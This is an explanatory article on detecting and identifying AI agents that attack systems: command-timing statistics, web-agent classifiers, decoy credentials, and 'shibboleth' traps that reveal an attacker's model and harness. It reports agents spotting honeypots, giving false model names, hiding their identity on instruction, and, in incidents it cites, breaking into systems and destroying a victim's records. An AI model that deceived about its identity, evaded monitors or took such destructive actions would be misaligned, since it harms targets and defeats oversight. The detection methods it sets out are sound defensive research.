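A defender can also analyse timing without planting anything, as long as the log records when each command started. The mean gap between commands measures the visitor's pace, and the standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically differ from that mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which measures how uneven the gaps are regardless of pace. It is near zero when the gaps are almost equal and one or more when they are very irregular.

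These three visitors are invented to fit the description that Ballmer and other practitioners give:

| Visitor | Gaps between commands, in seconds | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Person | 6, 15, 9, 40, 12, 90, 20, 8 | 25 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Agent | 0.2, 0.3, 6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 12, 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

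The agent works faster than a person, but its timing is less even than a script's. A defender who looked only at its average pace might mistake it for a fairly slow script.

There is some measured evidence that people enter commands slowly. In *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) recorded 4,439 commands from 50 students in training sessions of about two hours. Each student entered about 89 commands on average, or one every 80 seconds or so. The average does not show how much the gaps between commands varied.

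*LLMs as Hackers* (2023) compared human penetration testers with language models on the same Linux exercises. One tester who was stuck entered 12 commands in five minutes. The models issued more commands in the same time, but their pace depended on the system that ran them, so the experiment doesn't establish a typical speed for agents.

The table's agent row is based mostly on practitioners' experience, and the marimo case doesn't fit it well. The four gaps that can be calculated from Clark's report are 18, 13, 8 and 22 seconds. Their mean is about 15 seconds, which is closer to the table's figure for a person than to its figure for an agent. Their coefficient of variation is about 0.3, lower than the table gives for either. Four gaps are too few to establish a pattern, but a rule based on pace could easily have classified this intruder as a person.

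The marimo intruder would also have failed the 1.7-second test, so the 2024 honeypot would have counted it as a probable human even if it had obeyed the planted message. Reworr and Volkov set their limit using one model and simple requests. An agent can take much longer if it reasons at length before each step or its model runs on a busy server.

The log can distort timing as well. Švábenský and colleagues' tool records a command when it starts, so each gap includes the time the previous command took to run. If a script runs a three-minute network scan between two quick commands, its gaps look very uneven, even though it never paused between commands. Measuring from the end of one command to the start of the next would avoid this, but the log must record both times.

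### Telling web agents from other visitors

Researchers have measured agents much more thoroughly on websites. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, June 2026) combines network, browser and behavioural traces from visits to a purpose-built website with seven test pages. On one page a button appeared only when the mouse was over a panel, and on another a confirmation came after a delay of up to three seconds. Six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and three traditional web crawlers each visited 30 times, and 30 people visited once each.

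Kang and colleagues used an Extra Trees classifier, which combined the votes of 200 randomised decision trees. They trained it on 29 of the 30 visits of each kind and tested it on the remaining one of each, repeating this until they had tested it on every visit.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Settings offered when opening an encrypted connection (TLS) | 76.7% |
| Headers that the browser sends with each request (HTTP) | 82.0% |
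| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling behaviour | 100% |
| All four together | 100% |

The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents were nearly indistinguishable at the network level but could be told apart by how they moved the mouse and pressed keys. Skyvern filled in text fields without pressing any keys.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. They exclude the crawlers, which didn't run the page's recording script and so left no behaviour to analyse. Four of the six agents also skipped the last page in every run, and the classifier could see which pages a visitor had opened, so part of what it learned may be specific to this test. All 30 people used the same laptop, provided by the researchers, so the "human" network traces describe only one computer. With only 30 people tested, a method that made no mistakes on them could still be wrong about nearly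 10% of people in general.

Timing was worst at recognising people, with an F1 score of only 0.54 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The agents' rhythms also differed. OpenAI's agent sent short bursts of requests separated by long pauses, as Ballmer would predict, but Anthropic's was fast and steady and Google's was slow and steady. Timing also needs a long visit to be useful, as its average score was only about 0.3 after the first few requests.

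In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, some ordinary automation tools and human visitors to nine decoy websites and classified 1,370 visits without using behaviour. Network address and TLS together gave 80.6% accuracy, browser characteristics such as screen size and permissions gave 93.1%, and all of these together gave 99.3%. Agents running on the researchers' own computers were hard to tell from people by network evidence, since they shared an address with them and used much the same browsers. Some agents' stealth modes often made them easier to spot, because the disguise was inconsistent.

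Behaviour is less reliable for telling agents from people on unfamiliar tasks. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students booking flights, shopping and using a forum. A classifier using only behaviour scored 0.9994 when its training data included all three tasks, but 0.63 on flight booking when that task was left out. Adding browser characteristics raised the score to 0.97. Within a single action, the agents looked like scripts. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and those that typed with individual keystrokes usually left average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between them, far shorter and more regular than people's.

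Whether such differences hold elsewhere depends on what causes them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to show gaps of under a second while acting and over a second while waiting for the model. Their detector found every agent, but it relied on traces of the software operating the browser, which produces clicks without the stream of movements a physical mouse creates. An ordinary script using the same software would leave similar traces. The human recordings also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents did ten other tasks, so the detector may have learned some differences between the tasks.

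They also trained four classifiers that knew only two categories, humans and bots. Three of them misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agents as people. Adding a separate category for agents removed these errors in the experiment, which suggests that a company's existing bot filter may fail simply because nobody has trained it on agents.

### What carries over to a production SIEM

The strongest web evidence came from code in the page that recorded mouse movements and keystrokes. A SIEM doesn't normally collect these, and an intruder working through a command line produces no mouse movements. A SIEM usually has network addresses, request headers and event times, which were the weaker layers in Kang and colleagues' test.

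Endpoint detection tools record when commands start, so a defender could calculate the gaps between them. How useful the gaps are depends on the machine. On a developer's laptop, Codex installing Python and a hijacked Codex stealing passwords would probably have similar timing. On a database server where nobody is supposed to run an agent, bursts of commands with uneven pauses would be worth investigating, even if the cause turned out to be an administrator's script.

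Decoys carry over better, because they don't require the defender to identify the kind of intruder at all. Bridges and colleagues call a decoy a "canary" when its purpose is to reveal a break-in quickly. A company can put a fake password among its real ones and use this rule:

```
Condition:  any login attempt with a password that
            exists only as a decoy
Threshold:  1
Action:     raise an alert
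```

The rule doesn't use time windows, source addresses or working hours, so the 11 addresses in the first marimo intrusion would not have affected it. If curious employees and a security scanner trigger it 12 times a year and an intruder triggers it once, about 8% of the alerts are real, compared with 1% in the earlier example of 10,000 agent sessions a day. More importantly, analysts get 12 false alarms a year instead of about 36,500.

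Alerting an analyst to every interaction with a honeypot works inside a company's network. Honeypots on the open internet have just as few legitimate visitors, but bots interacted with the Palisade honeypot millions of times, and alerting an analyst each time would be pointless.

A decoy also catches only intruders who touch it. GTG-1002's agent tried stolen credentials on every system it could find, and the second marimo intruder copied every secret in the cluster, so a fake password would have had a good chance of catching both. The first marimo intruder apparently requested a single SSH key, so a fake key would have helped only if the intruder had chosen it.

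Harmless agents may weaken the assumption that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy. A coding agent that searches a developer's whole home folder could open a fake password file while looking for something else. Alerts for reading the file would then produce more false alarms than before, but alerts for logging in with the password should still produce fairly few.

Roh and colleagues tested decoys in front of working web applications. Before each attack, a language model read the application's code and planned fake pages and credentials. A router then sent any client that touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak spot to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real targets without this defence and five with it. ARTEX, running on a DeepSeek model, compromised 20 of 40 without it and none with it, although nine of its 40 runs against the decoys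 were invalid. On 20 new applications, the number ARTEX compromised fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's attack still succeeded, but only against the copy.

The experiment was easier than production because every request from the attacker arrived through a single channel, so the router could always identify its source. A real router would have to recognise clients by session or address, and it would treat an intruder who changed address as an unknown visitor. Roh and colleagues also used an automated crawler for harmless traffic, which is a much easier test than a site's real customers and their agents.

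Some attacking agents can now recognise decoys, though ARTEX sometimes labelled one planted item as fake and reported another as genuine.

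## Identifying the model and harness behind an attack

A decoy can show that an AI agent has visited without showing which agent it was. An agent combines a model, which chooses the actions, with a harness, which supplies the tools and runs the commands. Attackers can pair the two as they like. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a DeepSeek model running in a harness called Hermes Agent in one 2026 campaign. It could do so because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

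In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify both the model and the harness behind an attack from the target's side alone. They used decoy services that release their contents only to a visitor who supplies revealing input. They call these services shibboleth traps, after a story in the Book of Judges in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" gave away who they were.

### What the target can see

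Anyone who can question a model directly can identify it fairly easily. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions.

An organisation under attack receives the agent's network requests and, if the agent breaks in, can record the commands it runs. It can't see the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the tool calls behind those requests, which are on the attacker's computer. The model's provider, such as Anthropic in the 2025 espionage campaign, sees the conversation but not the target's logs.

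The defender does control the decoy, though. One decoy in the Shibboleth study is an MCP server that appears to hold access keys and database passwords for electrical substations. To get them, a visitor must state which model it is running and write several short texts, such as an entry for the operators' log. MCP has an optional setting that lets a server request text from the visitor's model. The decoy requires this setting and adds a field for the model's name.

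The earlier honeypots planted messages addressed to language models. The Shibboleth team compared this method with the compulsory field on five models. The field obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while a published prompt injection asking for the same information obtained it in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection as an attack on themselves, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the team analysed for this, they concluded that the machine was a honeypot. No agent treated the compulsory field as hostile during the attack.

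### How revealing a request is

Some requests reveal more than others. Nearly every agent that attacks a login page tries "admin", but two agents that write a log entry will probably word it differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, which compares how often two attacker configurations (combinations of model and harness) give each possible answer:

```
distance between configurations A and B =
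    half the sum, over all possible answers, of
    the difference between A's share and B's share,
    ignoring minus signs

score of a request =
    average distance over all pairs of configurations
```

Here are invented answers from three configurations to two requests:

| Request | Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a username | "admin" | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| | "root" | 20% | 30% | 50% |
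| Write a log entry | begins "Operator" | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| | begins "Planned" | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| | begins with another word | 5% | 5% | 80% |

For the username, A and B differ by 10 points on each answer, so their distance is half of 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.10. The other distances follow in the same way:

```
             A and B   A and C   B and C   Score
Username:     0.10      0.30      0.20     0.20
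Log entry:    0.85      0.80      0.80     0.82
```

A score of 0 means that every configuration answers alike, and 1 means that their answers never overlap. The score also determines how well a defender can guess which configuration gave an answer. If two configurations are equally likely, the best guess from one answer is right with probability (1 + distance) / 2. On average, the guess is right 60% of the time for the username, only slightly better than chance, and 91% of the time for the first word of the log entry.

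Nobody can calculate a real request's score, because the full range of answers is unknown. Shibboleth estimated the score by having agents attack trial versions of each decoy, then checking whether another model could sort the recorded visits by attacker. A separate agent revised the decoy after each round. Shibboleth also asked the attacking agents afterwards whether they had suspected a trap.

### The name the agent declares

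The simplest route to the model is to read the name it enters. Agents often enter several, however. In one run Claude Sonnet 5, working in Hermes Agent, made eight attempts to open a session with the MCP decoy:

| Attempt | Declared model | Decoy's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | refused |
| 2 | GPT-4o | refused |
| 3 | GPT-4o mini | refused |
| 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | refused |
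| 5 | Claude 3 Opus | refused |
| 6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | refused |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 5 | accepted |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | refused |

Most of the false names are those of retired models, perhaps because these appear often in training data. Of the 15 models in the study, 13 falsely claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The decoy therefore rejects names on a list of common false ones. It also rejects badly formed names, but never shows an example of a well-formed one, because agents would copy it.

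The rule is to take the first valid declaration, meaning the first that has the right format, names a language model and is not on the list. In the run above, that is attempt 7. The rule was right in 89% of all runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name entered. It failed in only one of the runs in which the agent ever gave its true name.

The rule needs no earlier record of a model, so it can identify one that the defender has never seen. In a small trial on the open internet, a decoy recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. The team had not included either the model or the harness in its tests.

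### Writing style

The other method compares the text an agent writes with stored samples from known models. Software breaks the text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to sequences that are frequent in this text and rare elsewhere. It then compares the list of weights with the average list for each known model using cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (identical proportions).

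This invented example uses three sequences, which might come from "verified", "ensure" and "rollback":

| Sequence | New visitor | Samples from model A | Samples from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "veri" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "ensu" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "roll" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

```
similarity = sum of the products of matching weights
             / (length of one list x length of the other)

length     = square root of the sum of the squared weights

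With A:  0.41 / (0.678 x 0.616) = 0.98
With B:  0.19 / (0.678 x 0.735) = 0.38
```

The visitor is probably model A. The real lists are much longer, and the software first subtracts the average of all the stored samples so that wording common to every model doesn't make them look alike. A defender can add a new model by running a few attacks with it and storing the average, without retraining anything. More elaborate methods did no better in the team's trials.

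### How the harness shows

The harness has little influence on what an agent writes, so the Shibboleth team built a separate decoy to identify the harness. The decoy imitates a system that installs software on a fleet of machines and relies on three differences in how harnesses run commands.

One is the masking of secrets. Some harnesses shorten passwords and keys in a command's output before the model reads it. The decoy's log contains three credentials, any of which lets the visitor continue:

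| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | whole | shortened | whole | whole |
| Two-part token | shortened | whole | whole | whole |
| Three-part token | shortened | shortened | whole | whole |

If the agent logs in with the whole two-part token, the harness is not Hermes Agent. If it uses the whole three-part token, only OpenCode and Claude Code remain as candidates. A login attempt with a shortened credential identifies the harness more directly, because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten credentials in different ways.

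The way a harness handles slow commands is further evidence of its identity. The decoy takes 150 seconds to answer one request that an agent would expect to finish immediately. Some harnesses cut the command off at a fixed limit. Others leave it running and let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open.

The decoy also tests whether the harness runs tool calls in parallel. It prompts the agent to check several machines and takes a second or two to answer each check. Parallel checks overlap in the log, while sequential checks each start only after the previous one has finished.

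The software keeps only the harnesses that fit every observation. It treats some observations only as hints, however, because a model can produce the same effect as a harness, for example by setting its own time limit.

### How often the identification was right

The main test used 15 models and three harnesses, plus a fourth harness, Claude Code, for Claude Opus 5 only. The agents received one of seven tasks, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed. To identify the model, the combined method uses a valid declared name if there is one and writing style otherwise.

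| What the study identified | Evidence | Candidates | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Declared name | 15 | 84–90% |
| Model | Writing style | 15 | 45–54% |
| Model | Writing style, on a task missing from the samples | 15 | 36–54% |
| Model | Writing style, in a harness missing from the samples | 15 | 41–51% |
| Model | Name, then writing style | 15 | 90–92% |
| Harness | Masking, time limits and parallel calls | 4 | 92% |

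The ranges cover different decoys. A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style is informative, but most of the accuracy comes from the declared name. Adding style to the name raised accuracy by only two or three points. Style alone also works much better for some models than others. It identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

The harness result rests on fewer runs. The published percentages fit 66 correct answers out of 72, which would put the true rate plausibly between 83% and 96%. Because Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, some of its distinguishing behaviour may have come from the model. Half of the six errors came from sessions too short to contain useful evidence.

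An attacker can tell an agent to hide its identity. To test this, the team ran six models on one decoy and instructed them to give the name of a model outside the study, which they did in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on the declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined result fell too, because the method accepted any valid name as correct. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

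The team then changed the rule to accept a declared name only if the collection includes samples of that model, and to use writing style otherwise. This restored the combined result to 79%, but the rule would still accept a false name that belongs to another model in the collection, a case the test did not cover. It would also no longer accept the name of an unfamiliar model such as DeepSeek-V4.1. A defender could instead flag any visit in which the declared name and the writing style do not match.

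The 77% also looks optimistic, because the test with six models was evidently easier than the one with all 15. Before the six models were told to conceal anything, 81% of their runs were identified by their style, compared with 54% for all 15 models on the same decoy.

### Shell commands and browser clicks

Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) reports a higher figure, 98%, for identifying the model behind an agent from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. Companies already record commands, so this method might be easier to use outside a honeypot. But according to Pasquini and colleagues, *Trace* tested one model from each of seven families, and all the agents attacked the same scenario, so the classifier only had to distinguish seven quite different models doing the same thing. *Trace* also does not cover identifying the harness.

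The best evidence on how changed conditions affect identification comes from browsing agents. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in one browser harness on Wikipedia questions and Amazon shopping tasks. Code in the pages recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and their timing. The headline F1 score of 0.96 is for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks, and the average across all 14 models was 0.73 to 0.79.

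| Classifier tested on | Models | Average F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks and website it had learned from | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Other tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| The other website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| The harness it had learned from | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| A different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |

In the browsing study, changing the harness made the classifier almost useless, though training it on both harnesses restored most of its accuracy. In the Shibboleth study, an unfamiliar harness lowered the writing-style method's score by no more than four points. The difference is probably because a harness passes on the model's prose mostly unchanged but determines how the model clicks and how long each step takes. Timing was the strongest evidence in the browsing study, and random delays badly weakened the classifier until the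 researchers retrained it on delayed visits.

Kang and colleagues used the reverse design to distinguish web agents. They ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that any differences came from the harness. The task is harder with a real visitor than in either study because both the model and the harness are unknown.

### Closed sets and laboratory runs

Most of these tests use a closed set, where the true answer is always one of the candidates, but this may not hold outside the laboratory. Suppose 40% of the agents that attack a decoy run a model missing from the stored samples. The writing-style method always returns the nearest known model, so it misidentifies all of these agents. If it correctly identifies 54% of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 54%, or about 32%.

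A classifier that could label a model "unknown" would help, but this is difficult too. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed each model in turn from the training data and measured how well a classifier detected that it was unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Most models scored above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was removed, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, so the classifier tended to mistake it for a familiar model.

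Identification also gets harder with more candidate models. The browsing classifier scored 0.97 on one set of Wikipedia questions when choosing between two models, but 0.78 when choosing among 14. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten coding agents were identifiable by their working habits, but that similar models, and models trained on one another's output, had similar habits. A longer list of candidates would include many such related models, making identification harder still.

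Laboratory conditions also make identification easier. Every visitor was an AI agent, so the classifiers never encountered people or ordinary scripts. The Shibboleth agents had instructions to attack the decoy, which a real intruder may never touch. The team also tuned its decoys on five of the 15 models it later tested, although it chose the five hardest to identify.

Real attackers may also look for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experimental attack agent, Rouxii, that recognised open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to a honeypot and in 19% when they did not. The laboratory was not fully disguised either, since in 20 of the 60 runs that compared the compulsory field with prompt injection, the agent looked up the machine's name and found the word "trap" in it.

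### Linking attacks and testing defences

Identifying the model and harness can help connect separate attacks, but it helps less when the combination is common. Suppose two companies each record an attack by the same model in the same harness. If that combination accounts for 20% of all agent attacks, one in five unrelated attacks would match by chance. If it accounts for 0.5%, only one in 200 would. Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode are popular and free to download, so a match on one of them with a widely used model is weak evidence that two attacks are connected.

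Instructions are more distinctive than software, because operators write their own. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) study scam chatbots in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They try to detect when two chatbots use the same hidden instructions, which could link scams that otherwise seem unrelated. They also identify the underlying model, so that investigators can trace a scam to the model's provider. If the criminals use a hosted model, the provider might then find their account.

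A defender who knows the software can also run it against a copy of the company's systems and see which detection rules fire. This could matter for rules that count events. In the same attack, a harness that runs four tool calls at once may pass a threshold of ten events in five minutes that a slower harness never reaches.

Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a risk to people who use browsing agents, because a malicious website that recognises the model could choose a prompt injection known to work on it.

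### Who is behind the agent, and why

A defender can learn a lot about an agent without learning who runs it. In the summer of 2026, an attack tool connected to a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The tool sent the decoy its complete instructions, as it would to a working model. The instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and they came with about 74 tool definitions.

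No ordinary target would see that much, yet the operators stayed anonymous. Identifying the model would not have helped, because the tool uses whatever exposed model it finds. The same people could attack with a different model each day, and tracing it would lead investigators to another victim.

The model and harness also don't reliably indicate intent. A company's own security testers can use the same ones as a criminal, and every attacker in the main Shibboleth test was working for the researchers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an OpenAI evaluation, but investigators could not have concluded that from the model alone. The data the agents accessed was a better clue. Elastic notes that the only customer content they accessed was solutions to hacking exercises, in five datasets.

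Outside investigators drew a similar conclusion from the agents' file names. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* points out that many of the scripts had "c2", short for command and control, in their names. The investigators thought this was typical of a hacking exercise, because a real attacker would be unlikely to label malicious files so openly. They were right about this case, but the clue is weak. The JADEPUFFER agent was also open about what it was doing, explaining its choice of targets in code comments while it destroyed a real victim's records.
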